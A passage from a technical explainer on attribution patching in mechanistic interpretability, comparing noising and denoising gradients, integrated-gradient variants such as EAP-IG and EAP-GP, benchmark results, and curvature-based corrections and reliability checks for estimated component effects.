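Syed and colleagues didn't test the corrupted gradient. It wouldn't necessarily underestimate an edge's effect, even on a concave curve, where the slope at the far end is too small, because an edge carries only part of the difference between the prompts and the corrupted run changes everything else too.

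### Comparing noising with denoising

Kramár and colleagues come closest to comparing the two directions in an appendix to their work. They used Pythia-12B and AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, which recomputes the attention weights when it patches queries and keys. For indirect object prompts, they plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank under three metrics, and the choice of metric made little difference. When they measured the true effects by denoising instead of noising, the ranking looked "notably worse", and they had no satisfactory explanation. They published scatter plots but no correlations or error rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

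They also don't state which run supplied the gradient for the denoising plots. If it was the clean run, the estimates were for noising while the true effects were for denoising, so interactions alone could make the ranking worse. If it was the corrupted run, the result would be evidence that gradients taken there are less accurate, at least for this task.

The prompts may also have contributed. In the clean prompts, one of two names occurs twice, as in "Michael and Jessica … Michael". The corrupted prompts introduce a third name instead, as in "Michael and Jessica … Ashley", so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts would therefore change the task. Some heads depend on other heads having detected a repeated name, which the corrupted prompts lack, so denoising one of these dependent heads alone may have almost no effect. When many true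 effects are close to zero, their ranking is hard for any estimate to reproduce.

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have computed both gradients for the same components and compared each with exact noising and exact denoising. Both conventions remain in use. Baroni and colleagues took the gradient in the corrupted run, while *Beyond Patching* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describe taking it in the clean run.

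The experiment would not take much compute on a small model. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so patching each one exactly in both directions takes 288 forward passes per prompt pair, and the second gradient adds one backward pass. The experiment would have to cover several models, because accuracy varies a lot between them. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model. For π0.5, the estimates had the wrong sign for one type of change and were too small in the later layers for the other types.

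Without such a comparison, the intended use is a better guide than any general claim about accuracy. The clean gradient suits a search for everything the model needs. It also takes less computation when one clean prompt has several corrupted versions. With five corrupted prompts, noising estimates need one backward pass and denoising estimates need five. The corrupted gradient suits a search for activations that can restore the answer by themselves, or for redundant components that noising would miss. In either case, the logit difference is the safest metric because it doesn't saturate when the model is confident in one run.

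## Using both runs or points between them

Averaging gradients from both runs, or from several points between them, accounts for some of the change in slope that a single gradient misses. The average estimates different quantities depending on which other activations also move, so it helps to start with one component moving alone.

### Two slopes on one component's path

For the cubic polynomial used earlier, a gap of 4 changes the metric by 6.24. The table shows the changes predicted using different slopes along that path.

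| Where the slope comes from | Slope | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean end (x = 0) | 1.00 | 4.00 | +2.24 |
| Far end (x = 4) | 2.28 | 9.12 | −2.88 |
| Mean of the two ends | 1.64 | 6.56 | −0.32 |
| Midpoint (x = 2) | 1.52 | 6.08 | +0.16 |

Averaging the two ends is the trapezoid rule, and using the middle is the midpoint rule. To derive their errors, let s be the slope of m(t) at the midpoint of the path and b its second derivative there, and suppose that its third derivative has a constant value k. The slope along the path is then

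m′(t) = s + b(t − ½) + ½k(t − ½)².

The true change is the average of m′(t) over the path. The term with b averages to zero, and (t − ½)² averages to 1/12, so the true change is s + k/24. At the two ends the b terms cancel and (t − ½)² is ¼, so the mean of the end slopes is s + k/8. Therefore

midpoint error = k/24

trapezoid error = k/24 − k/8 = −k/12.

For the polynomial, k = 4³ × 0.06 = 3.84, which gives the errors of 0.16 and −0.32 in the table. If the third derivative varies, each formula still holds with k evaluated at some point on the path. Both rules remove the quadratic term of the error. Since k is at most L‖δ‖³ in size, the midpoint error is at most L‖δ‖³/24 and the trapezoid error at most L‖δ‖³/12.

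These bounds don't help much when the slope changes abruptly. In the earlier example where the logit difference falls from 4 to −4, the probability of "Mary" falls by 0.96, but using the slope at either end, or the mean of the two, gives an estimate of −0.14. The slope at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, gives −2.0. Averaging the slopes at the centres of five equal segments of the path gives −0.97.

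For a single component, though, none of these methods saves compute. The slope at the far end requires a run with the component patched, and that run's output gives the exact effect. The midpoint slope requires its own forward and backward pass, about three times the compute of an exact patch. Averaging gradients saves compute only when many components share the same runs.

### Averaging the gradients of the two whole runs

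One backward pass through each of the clean and corrupted runs gives gradients for every component. Averaging the two sets of gradients adds only one backward pass to ordinary attribution patching, which already needs both forward passes. But in the corrupted run everything else has changed too, so the average isn't the trapezoid rule for a path along which only one component changes.

For a quadratic metric, what it estimates follows from the earlier formulas for noising and denoising, with clean slope g, curvature h and interaction c. With both effects again counted as changes from clean to corrupted,

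mean of the two estimates = g + c/2 + h/2

mean of the two true effects = g + c/2 + h/2.

Averaging the gradients cancels the curvature errors but leaves half of the interaction. For a quadratic metric, the averaged gradient therefore gives exactly the mean of the noising and denoising effects.

In the two-component example, the gradients for u are 2 and 3 and those for v are 1 and 4, so both components score 2.5. The true effects are 1 and 4 for each, which also average 2.5. The scores add up to 5, the whole difference between the runs, whereas the noising effects add up to 2 and the denoising effects to 8. The total comes out right because, if both components move together, the slope of a quadratic metric changes at a constant rate, and the trapezoid rule is exact for such a slope. (This requires components that don't feed each other and that together carry the whole difference between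 the runs. Scores from different layers still count some effects twice.)

This average is useful for dividing the total change among components, and it splits each interaction equally between the two involved. It also suits a first search, when the researcher doesn't know whether components depend on each other or duplicate each other. A and B each score −½ in both the AND and the OR circuit, so the average misses neither component.

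For the same reason, the average can't be used to distinguish the two circuits. That requires the separate noising and denoising scores. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average. If F(u, v) = u − 2uv, noising u raises the metric by 1 when v is clean but lowers it by 1 when v is corrupted, so the average is zero. The researcher has already computed both scores, so it makes sense to keep them alongside their mean.

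Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the corrupted gradient gives an estimate of −5.4 and the clean gradient gives zero. Their average is −2.7, which is the true change. The match is exact because that example is symmetric, but the average will generally be closer to the true change than the clean gradient's estimate of zero.

The identity can fail for metrics with terms beyond the second order. Suppose a behaviour needs three components, so the metric is A × B × C. Each has a clean gradient of 1 and a corrupted gradient of 0, so each scores −½. That is still the mean of its noising and denoising effects, but the three scores add up to −1.5, while the total change is −1. The failure is worse in the earlier saturating AND circuit, σ(10(A + B − 1.5)), where A's noising and denoising effects average −0.50 but the averaged gradient gives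 −0.03 because the metric is flat in both runs.

### Integrated gradients

Taking gradients at more points can capture the steep part of such a curve. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, averages the gradient along a path between two inputs and multiplies that average by the gap. In the saturating AND circuit, moving A and B together and averaging over five points gives −0.50 for each. Averaging over only two points, the clean end and the middle, gives −0.07.

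Researchers have adapted the method to internal activations in several ways, which differ in what they move. The table gives the number of combined forward and backward passes each version needs to score GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on one prompt pair. These counts are for five points on each path, with each head patched at all positions together.

| What moves | What a head's score estimates | Passes |
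|---|---|---|
| One head | Its own noising effect | 720 |
| All heads in one layer | Its share of the effect of noising those heads together | 60 |
| All activations in the model | An average of its effects in partly corrupted runs | 5 |
| The input embeddings | The same, but the model computes the intermediate activations | 5 |

When only one head is moved, the integral equals that head's exact noising effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using ten points per head requires 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call it infeasible. Measuring the effect directly with exact patching needs only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, roughly a thirtieth of the compute.

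Moving a whole layer at once takes much less compute, because all its heads share the same passes. The scores in a layer add up to the effect of noising those heads together, apart from the error of using a limited number of points. Each score includes a share of the interactions within the layer. With the three-way AND, each component scores −⅓, which gives the correct total of −1.

The two remaining versions need the same few passes regardless of the number of components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the version that moves all activations, which they found in the code of a circuit-finding library by Miller and colleagues. That code blends each component's current output with its corrupted output. This also scales down the gradient passing through the component, so an effect that travels through several later components shrinks at each one.

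Hanna and colleagues' own method, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings. It extends Syed and colleagues' edge version of attribution patching, known as EAP. For each point on the path, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' embeddings, for example 60% clean and 40% corrupted, and runs the model on the blend. It averages the resulting gradients and multiplies them by the gap between the two original runs. (Zhang and Wang use the name EAP-IG for the version that moves all activations.)

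An internal activation may change at a varying rate even though the embeddings move at a constant one, and EAP-IG doesn't account for this. Suppose a component's activation is t³ when the input is a fraction t of the way to the corrupted prompt, and the metric is the square of the activation. Both go from 0 to 1. The metric's gradient with respect to the activation is 2t³, which averages 0.5 over the path, so EAP-IG gives a score of 0.5 when the true change is 1. A correct integral would multiply each gradient by the activation's change at that point.

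Integrated gradients are therefore guaranteed to add up to the total change for the embeddings but not, in general, for the components after them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute this guarantee to EAP-IG without limiting it to the embeddings.

The error also depends on where the points are placed. Hanna and colleagues divide the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each step. The average therefore includes the clean prompt but not the corrupted one, and with m = 1 the method reduces to ordinary EAP. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the middle of each step instead, which takes no extra compute. For smooth curves, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to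 it. On the polynomial with a gap of 4, the true value is 6.24. Five points at the ends of the steps give 5.74, and five midpoints give 6.23.

### Better circuits without smaller errors

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges, using six tasks, including indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They used the scores to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges (up to 2,000 where necessary), then ran the model on clean prompts with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit. A circuit is faithful if the model keeps its original performance in this test.

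EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The difference was largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential for the task. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

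Hanna and colleagues tried 2 to 50 steps between the two runs on three tasks and found similar, high faithfulness with any number above two. They chose five to leave a margin. For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer steps may be enough for finding circuits because the clean and corrupted activations are closer together than an image and its blank baseline, or because accuracy matters less for this task.

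Their measurements support the second explanation. Compared with exact noising, EAP-IG's errors were not consistently lower than EAP's, and the difference was tiny relative to the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but ranked the full list of edges less accurately than EAP's. EAP-IG did better on the top 50 or so edges, where its ranking generally overlapped more with the exact one.

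Some of the error is expected, because moving the whole prompt doesn't estimate the effect of noising one edge. The faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges together, so a score that includes interactions may suit it better than a perfect estimate of each edge's separate effect. That would help explain why circuits based on exact patching weren't always the most faithful.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the plain average of the clean and corrupted gradients, at Nanda's suggestion. Five-step EAP-IG beat it only on subject-verb agreement. Two-step EAP-IG, which never reaches the corrupted prompt, did worse than the plain average. Ordinary attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, the plain average about six, and five-step EAP-IG about 16. The plain average looks like the better first choice when the metric isn't flat in both runs.

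The plain average has not become the standard, however. CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, includes 13 methods for finding circuits and recommends EAP-IG as the default. It lists the plain average among the methods tested only on indirect object identification in GPT-2.

The choice of method matters a lot in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with RelP, which uses modified backward rules, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components found by either method, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

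### One gradient against several on MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on more models in a shared benchmark. The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the full model's logit difference and 1 if it recovers all of it. The main error score, circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and a horizontal line at 1, so lower is better. Random circuits score about 0.7. Both versions of EAP-IG used five steps, and the method in the last column moves the activations of one layer at a time.

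| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG, embeddings | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2-2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
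| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the embedding version performs best on average, but its lead on this measure is small. It beats EAP in four rows, ties in four and loses in three. Its average is 0.068 against EAP's 0.075, and all of that difference comes from Qwen on indirect objects. Moving activations takes more compute and does much worse with Llama on the science questions.

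Averaging gradients helps more consistently when scoring whole components instead of edges. The average distance falls from 0.39 with one gradient to 0.32 with several, and the score improves in 10 of the 11 rows. The component circuits are still much worse than the edge circuits, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching of edges had the best score on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow, or that the effects of changing edges one at a time poorly predict the effect of changing many together. If the second explanation is right, approximating exact patching more closely won't necessarily produce better circuits.

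Zhang and Wang later ran the benchmark's official evaluator on six of these combinations of model and task. EAP-IG with embeddings had a lower distance than EAP in three and a higher distance in the other three. The largest difference in the original results was much smaller this time, because EAP's distance for Qwen on indirect objects was 0.04 instead of 0.15.

EAP-IG did better in all six cases on the benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio. This ratio is the area under the same faithfulness curve, and it is higher for circuits that perform the task well. For Gemma on indirect objects, it rose from 1.28 to 3.29. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits often outperform the full model, which they can do by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The higher ratios are therefore evidence that EAP-IG finds helpful components, but not that it estimates every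 effect accurately.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in the competition that followed.

### A path that avoids flat regions

Some points on a straight path can fall where the gradient is close to zero and carries almost no information. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, plotted the gradient for one edge of GPT-2 Small on indirect objects and found this over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method builds a different path, starting from the clean activation. At each step, it computes the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output at the corrupted activation, and moves a fixed distance in that direction. It then averages the gradients at the points it has visited.

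They compared circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, using five steps for both EAP-IG and EAP-GP.

| Method | Indirect objects: faithfulness | Time | Greater-Than: faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The improvement on indirect objects is large, and more steps along the straight path probably wouldn't match it, since Hanna and colleagues found little benefit beyond three. But EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues estimated that it needs roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, so the implementation seems to matter. The gain was also much smaller on some tasks, such as gender bias, where EAP-GP scored 92.7% and EAP-IG 90.8%.

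EAP-GP's circuits are more faithful, but its estimates of individual effects aren't necessarily more accurate. Like EAP-IG, it multiplies the average gradient by the full gap instead of multiplying each step's gradient by the movement in that step. It can therefore exaggerate an effect if its points stay on the steep part of a curve. For example, on the logistic curve from 4 to −4, averaging the slopes at 1, 0 and −1 gives an estimate of −1.7, but the true change is −0.96. The exaggeration could still improve a ranking by raising the scores of edges that would score too low if the gradient were taken where the curve is flat.

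Using more steps in EAP-GP sometimes reduced faithfulness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted activation, where the direction of each step is noisy. A numerical integral should become more accurate with more points, so EAP-GP is better understood as a way to choose informative gradients than as a way to calculate an effect.

### The error that remains for single heads

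Zhang and Wang tested the version of integrated gradients that moves one head and keeps everything else clean, which should converge to the exact effect. The table gives the top-five error with ten points on each path.

| Task and model | One gradient | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 18.07% | 3.30% |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 3.16% |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 6.63% |
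| Indirect objects, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 17.26% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | 44.06% | 32.98% |
| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 24.62% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 31.95% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 40.57% |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 63.91% |

Ten gradients remove most of the error in the first two rows, but less than a quarter of it on facts. Zhang and Wang report using more points in only one case, Pythia-410M on indirect objects, and it didn't help. The error with 35 points was 18.47%. If the error came from approximating a smooth curve with too few points, going from 10 to 35 should have reduced it to about 5%, or below 2% with the midpoint rule. Zhang and Wang say this method recovers each head's exact effect and treat it as the most accurate result possible, but don't explain why so much error is left.

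Sharp jumps are one possible cause. If the metric changes only within 1% of the path, that stretch will usually fall between the points, even when there are 35 of them. Such jumps occur at the boundaries of stable regions in the residual stream, but they seem less likely when only one head's activations change.

Another possibility is that the integral and the exact patch measured slightly different things, perhaps because they replaced the head's output at different positions. That would fit the results of Zhang and Wang's correction, which uses second derivatives at several points. On facts, its errors were within about half a percentage point of the integral's in all three models. Similar errors don't prove that the estimates were the same, but this pattern would appear if both methods had converged to the same value and the exact patch had measured something else. The correction's 23.33%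 error on Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small doesn't fit this explanation as well.

Rounding could produce a similar pattern. Zhang and Wang computed gradients with 32-bit numbers but used mixed precision elsewhere. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.06 apart. If a model's logits used that format, rounding could obscure an exact effect of similar size while leaving the gradients smooth. They don't specify which calculations used lower precision. The low error for GPT-2 Small on indirect objects suggests rounding wasn't a problem there.

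A researcher can separate these explanations with little compute by recording the metric and its gradient at a few hundred points as one head moves from its clean to its corrupted activation. The run at the last point is an exact patch. If its effect differs from the reported one, the two experiments made different replacements or used different precision. If the effects agree, the curve will show whether the original points missed a sharp jump. A smooth curve would suggest a mistake in the gradients.

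## Checking and correcting the estimates

Attribution patching gives every component an estimate, but no sign of which estimates are wrong. A researcher can look for the wrong ones in this order:

1. Record how large each gap is relative to the residual stream.
2. Patch a sample of components exactly, including some with low estimates.
3. Where an estimate is far off, plot the metric as the activation moves across the gap.
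4. Flag other components whose estimates look doubtful.
5. Patch the flagged components exactly, or correct them if there are too many to patch.
6. Report the corruption and the linearization point along with the results.

### Gap sizes and a first sample

The activation gaps can all be computed from the two forward passes already run. For an attention head, the useful measure is the size of the change in its output to the residual stream, divided by the norm of the stream at that layer and position. This ratio has no established cutoff, and curvature varies too much between layers and models for one cutoff to suit them all. The ratios therefore mainly help in choosing which estimates to check first.

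The sample of components chosen for exact patching should include those with the largest ratios and a random selection of the rest. Zhang and colleagues sort neurons by the size of their estimates, divide the list into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each. In layers of 14,336 neurons, samples of 32 or 64 were about as useful for measuring the typical error as samples of 128.

A plot helps to explain why an estimate is far off. The researcher moves one activation from its clean value to its replacement in about 20 equal steps, reruns the later layers at each step and plots the metric. The slope at the start should equal gradient · δ. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake, such as taking the gradient from the wrong position or the wrong run. A curve that starts steeply and then flattens leads to an overestimate, and one that starts flat and then drops leads to an underestimate.

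### Why the top scores aren't enough

Running exact patches on the highest-scoring components reveals overestimates, but it does not reveal false negatives, which are important components with estimates near zero. So even if the estimates for the top 50 components match the exact results perfectly, that is no evidence that the list includes every important component.

Kramár and colleagues trace false negatives to two causes, one of which is saturated attention. AtP* handles it by recomputing the attention weights. In the earlier example where a weight falls from 0.98 to 0.50, this replaces the estimated change of −0.07 with the true −0.48, so the gradient approximates only the effects downstream of the attention weights. Recomputing the weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

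The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is a third too large, it comes to −2.0 and the estimated total is zero. Some of the neurons that attribution patching ranked far too low in Pythia-12B had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

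AtP* reduces this problem with GradDrop, which recomputes the estimates once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages their absolute values. Blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 2.0. In a 12-layer model, this makes the average about 0.18, enough to move the neuron up the list. GradDrop needs roughly one extra backward pass per layer. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

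Neither fix guarantees that nothing important is missing, and neither does a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen low-scoring neurons all turn out to be unimportant, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the low-scoring neurons matter, but in a layer of 14,336 neurons that could still be about 700.

### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues test all the low-scoring components at once. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their examples). In each run, they patch a random subset of the rest, including each component with probability p. For each component, they use the same runs and subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. Every other component is as likely to be patched in one group of subsets as in the other, so if effects add up, the difference estimates that component's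 own effect.

This significance test assumes that a component has an effect of at least some size θ, rather than no effect as is usual, and checks whether the data rule that out. For example, suppose the difference for one component is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02. If the true effect were 0.10, the difference would be 2.5 standard errors below it, and a difference that small would occur less than 1% of the time. The researcher can therefore be 99% confident that the effect is below 0.10. The bound for the whole group is the smallest θ that the test rules out for every component.

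If effects add up, the standard error is approximately

√(sum of the squared effects of the other components / number of runs).

Setting the top components aside lowers the standard error. With 2,500 runs, the standard error is 0.02 if the squared effects of the remaining components add up to 1. If the top components stayed in and raised that sum to 25, it would be 0.10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

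Kramár and colleagues demonstrate the test on two cases. In the first, AtP* had missed a component with a large effect, and the test found it fairly early. In the second, which covered a distribution of prompts, AtP* had missed no components with large effects, and the bound kept falling as the runs accumulated. The test took far fewer passes in this case than checking 1,024 components on every prompt pair would have.

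The bound can be wrong when components interact. In the AND circuit, noising A alone changes the metric by −1, but noising A changes nothing if the subset also includes B. The average difference is −(1 − p), or only −0.5 when p is 0.5. In the OR circuit, the same calculation gives −p, although noising A alone has no effect. A small p reduces both errors, but with p = 0.01 and 2,500 runs, each component appears in only about 25 subsets, which may be too few for the averages to be roughly normal, as the test assumes. The test also bounds the average signed effect, so a component that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest will look unimportant.

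### A score for doubtful estimates

For flagging individual components, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, although a higher value means a less reliable estimate:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|).

The score is the size of the error's quadratic term, ½δᵀHδ, as a fraction of the estimate. For the polynomial x + 0.1x² + 0.01x³, starting at x = 0, the score is 0.1 times the length of the gap.

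| Gap | Estimate | Quadratic term | Score | Actual error / estimate (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| −4 | −4 | 1.60 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The score differs from the actual error ratio by at most L‖δ‖³/6 divided by the size of the estimate. For a gap of 4 or −4, that limit is 0.64/4 = 0.16, and the scores in the last two rows are off by exactly that amount. A threshold of 0.3 would flag both rows, although the error ratio for a gap of −4 is no worse than for a gap of 2.

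Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a relative error above 50% as a failure. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all components. It flagged 89% of the failures (recall), and 36% of the components it flagged were failures (precision). For every 1,000 components, these figures imply about 162 failures, of which the score flagged 144 and missed 18. It also flagged 256 components with acceptable estimates.

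The threshold seems more useful than the exact value of the score. The probability that a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen non-failure was 0.70. It would have been 0.79 if the score had only split the components at 0.3 and ranked those on each side at random. So among the flagged components, higher scores apparently didn't go with more failures. This probability rose above 0.97 in every model once Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest gaps or the smallest true effects, so most of the score's mistakes probably concern components that hardly matter.

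The score can still miss a serious error, because it measures curvature only at the clean activation. On the logistic curve that describes an attention weight, moving from x = 4, where the weight is 0.98, to x = −4 gives a score of 3.9, which is a clear warning. But at x = 0, where the weight is 0.5, the second derivative is zero, so moving from there to x = 4 gives a score of zero, even though the estimate is 1.0 and the true change is 0.48. In the ReLU example, the gradient and curvature are both zero at the start, so the score is 0/0.

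### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to correct the estimate:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½δᵀHδ.

The correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, so the researcher doesn't have to write out H, which is too large for most components. For an activation of 768 numbers, H has about 590,000 entries. Two backward passes are enough to compute Hδ. The first gives the gradient, and the researcher takes its dot product with the gap δ to get a single number. The second differentiates that number with respect to the activation, holding δ fixed, and the result is Hδ.

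For the two-number head, the quadratic term was 0.55, so the correction moves the estimate from −1.4 to −0.85. The true effect is −0.9.

The multi-step version divides the gap into K equal parts. At the start of each part, it computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product and uses them to estimate the change over that part. It then adds up the K estimates. Each part has a remainder of at most L(‖δ‖/K)³/6, so the total remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²). On the polynomial with a gap of 4, where the true change is 6.24, one step gives 5.60 and five steps give 6.21.

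The table shows the top-five error for attention heads in some of Zhang and Wang's tests.

| Task and model | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
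| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

Five correction steps remove 82% of the error for Llama on indirect objects, but the correction hardly helps on facts. Medians make the correction look more effective. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, one step lowered the median relative error from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the top-five error on facts only fell from 51.7% to 43.2%.

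In Pythia-410M, the error on indirect objects more than doubled with a one-step correction. The earlier curve 1 − e^(−x) shows how this can happen. For a gap of 4, the quadratic term changes the estimate from 4 to −4, while the true change is 0.98, so the error grows and the estimate has the wrong sign. Five steps give 0.86 on this curve, because each step is short enough for the quadratic approximation to work. In Pythia-410M, five steps only reduced the error to 18.03%, not far below the uncorrected error.

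The failure came from a name swap, the mildest corruption in these tests. In the same model, one correction step lowered the error on Greater-Than from 35.68% to 25.55%, even though those prompts replaced a token at random. A small change in the text therefore doesn't guarantee a small enough activation gap. The reliability score can help identify cases where the correction may fail. For 1 − e^(−x), the score is 2, which means the quadratic term is twice as large as the estimate, so there is little reason to expect later terms to be small. An exact patch is safer than a one-step correction when the score is above 1.

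Five steps of the multi-step correction take about as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten points on one head's path. Zhang and Wang found the two methods statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, with the multi-step correction ahead on the other two. Integrated gradients should do better on a smooth curve. On the polynomial, its error with ten midpoints is 0.0016, compared with 0.026 for five correction steps. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, which is one of the ties, the two errors are 23.33% and 32.98%, but Zhang and Wang give the paired difference as only 0.16 percentage points, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

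A separate correction for each component also takes more compute than an exact patch. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds for one Hessian-vector product and 0.009 seconds per exact patch when patching in batches of 16. One product took as long as about 15 exact patches.

Computing the reliability score first and correcting only the flagged components also saves little compute, because the score already contains δᵀHδ and the correction then takes only one addition. Zhang and Wang report that this approach gave 91% of the benefit for 26% of the compute on GPT-2, but flagging saves compute only if the next step is something other than that addition, such as an exact patch or a multi-step correction.

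### One product for all components

Using one Hessian-vector product for every component, as attribution patching does with one gradient, would save a great deal of compute, but it would not isolate each component's correction. A researcher can join all the gaps into one long vector, compute a single product and take each component's share of it, but that share also includes the component's interactions with all the others.

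The two-component example, F(u, v) = 2u + v + 3uv − u², shows the difference. Its matrix of second derivatives has −2 and 0 on the diagonal and 3 off the diagonal. With u alone, the correction is half of −2, which takes the estimate from 2 to the true noising effect of 1. With a shared product, both gaps are 1, so the share for u is −2 + 3 = 1. Half of that is 0.5, which moves the estimate from 2 to 2.5, away from the isolated effect of 1.

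Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients also gives 2.5 for u. The two calculations always agree when the metric is quadratic and heads in one layer carry the whole difference between the runs. The shared product has no advantage in that case, because the average needs only an ordinary backward pass through the corrupted run.

Zhang and Wang use both the shared and the isolated version. One appendix takes each component's share of the full product, but their analysis of selective correction uses only each component's own second derivatives, and their circuit benchmark scores each edge in isolation. The reported speed fits the shared version. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and 2.2 seconds with the correction. If the extra 1.4 seconds covered a separate product for each of the 384 heads, each product took less than 4 milliseconds. The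 low errors fit the isolated version better, because large interactions between components would have made the shared version's estimates differ from the exact patching results. The best accuracy and the best speed may therefore come from different versions. Users can check which version a software implementation uses by running it on F(u, v) and seeing whether the correction for u is −1 or 0.5.

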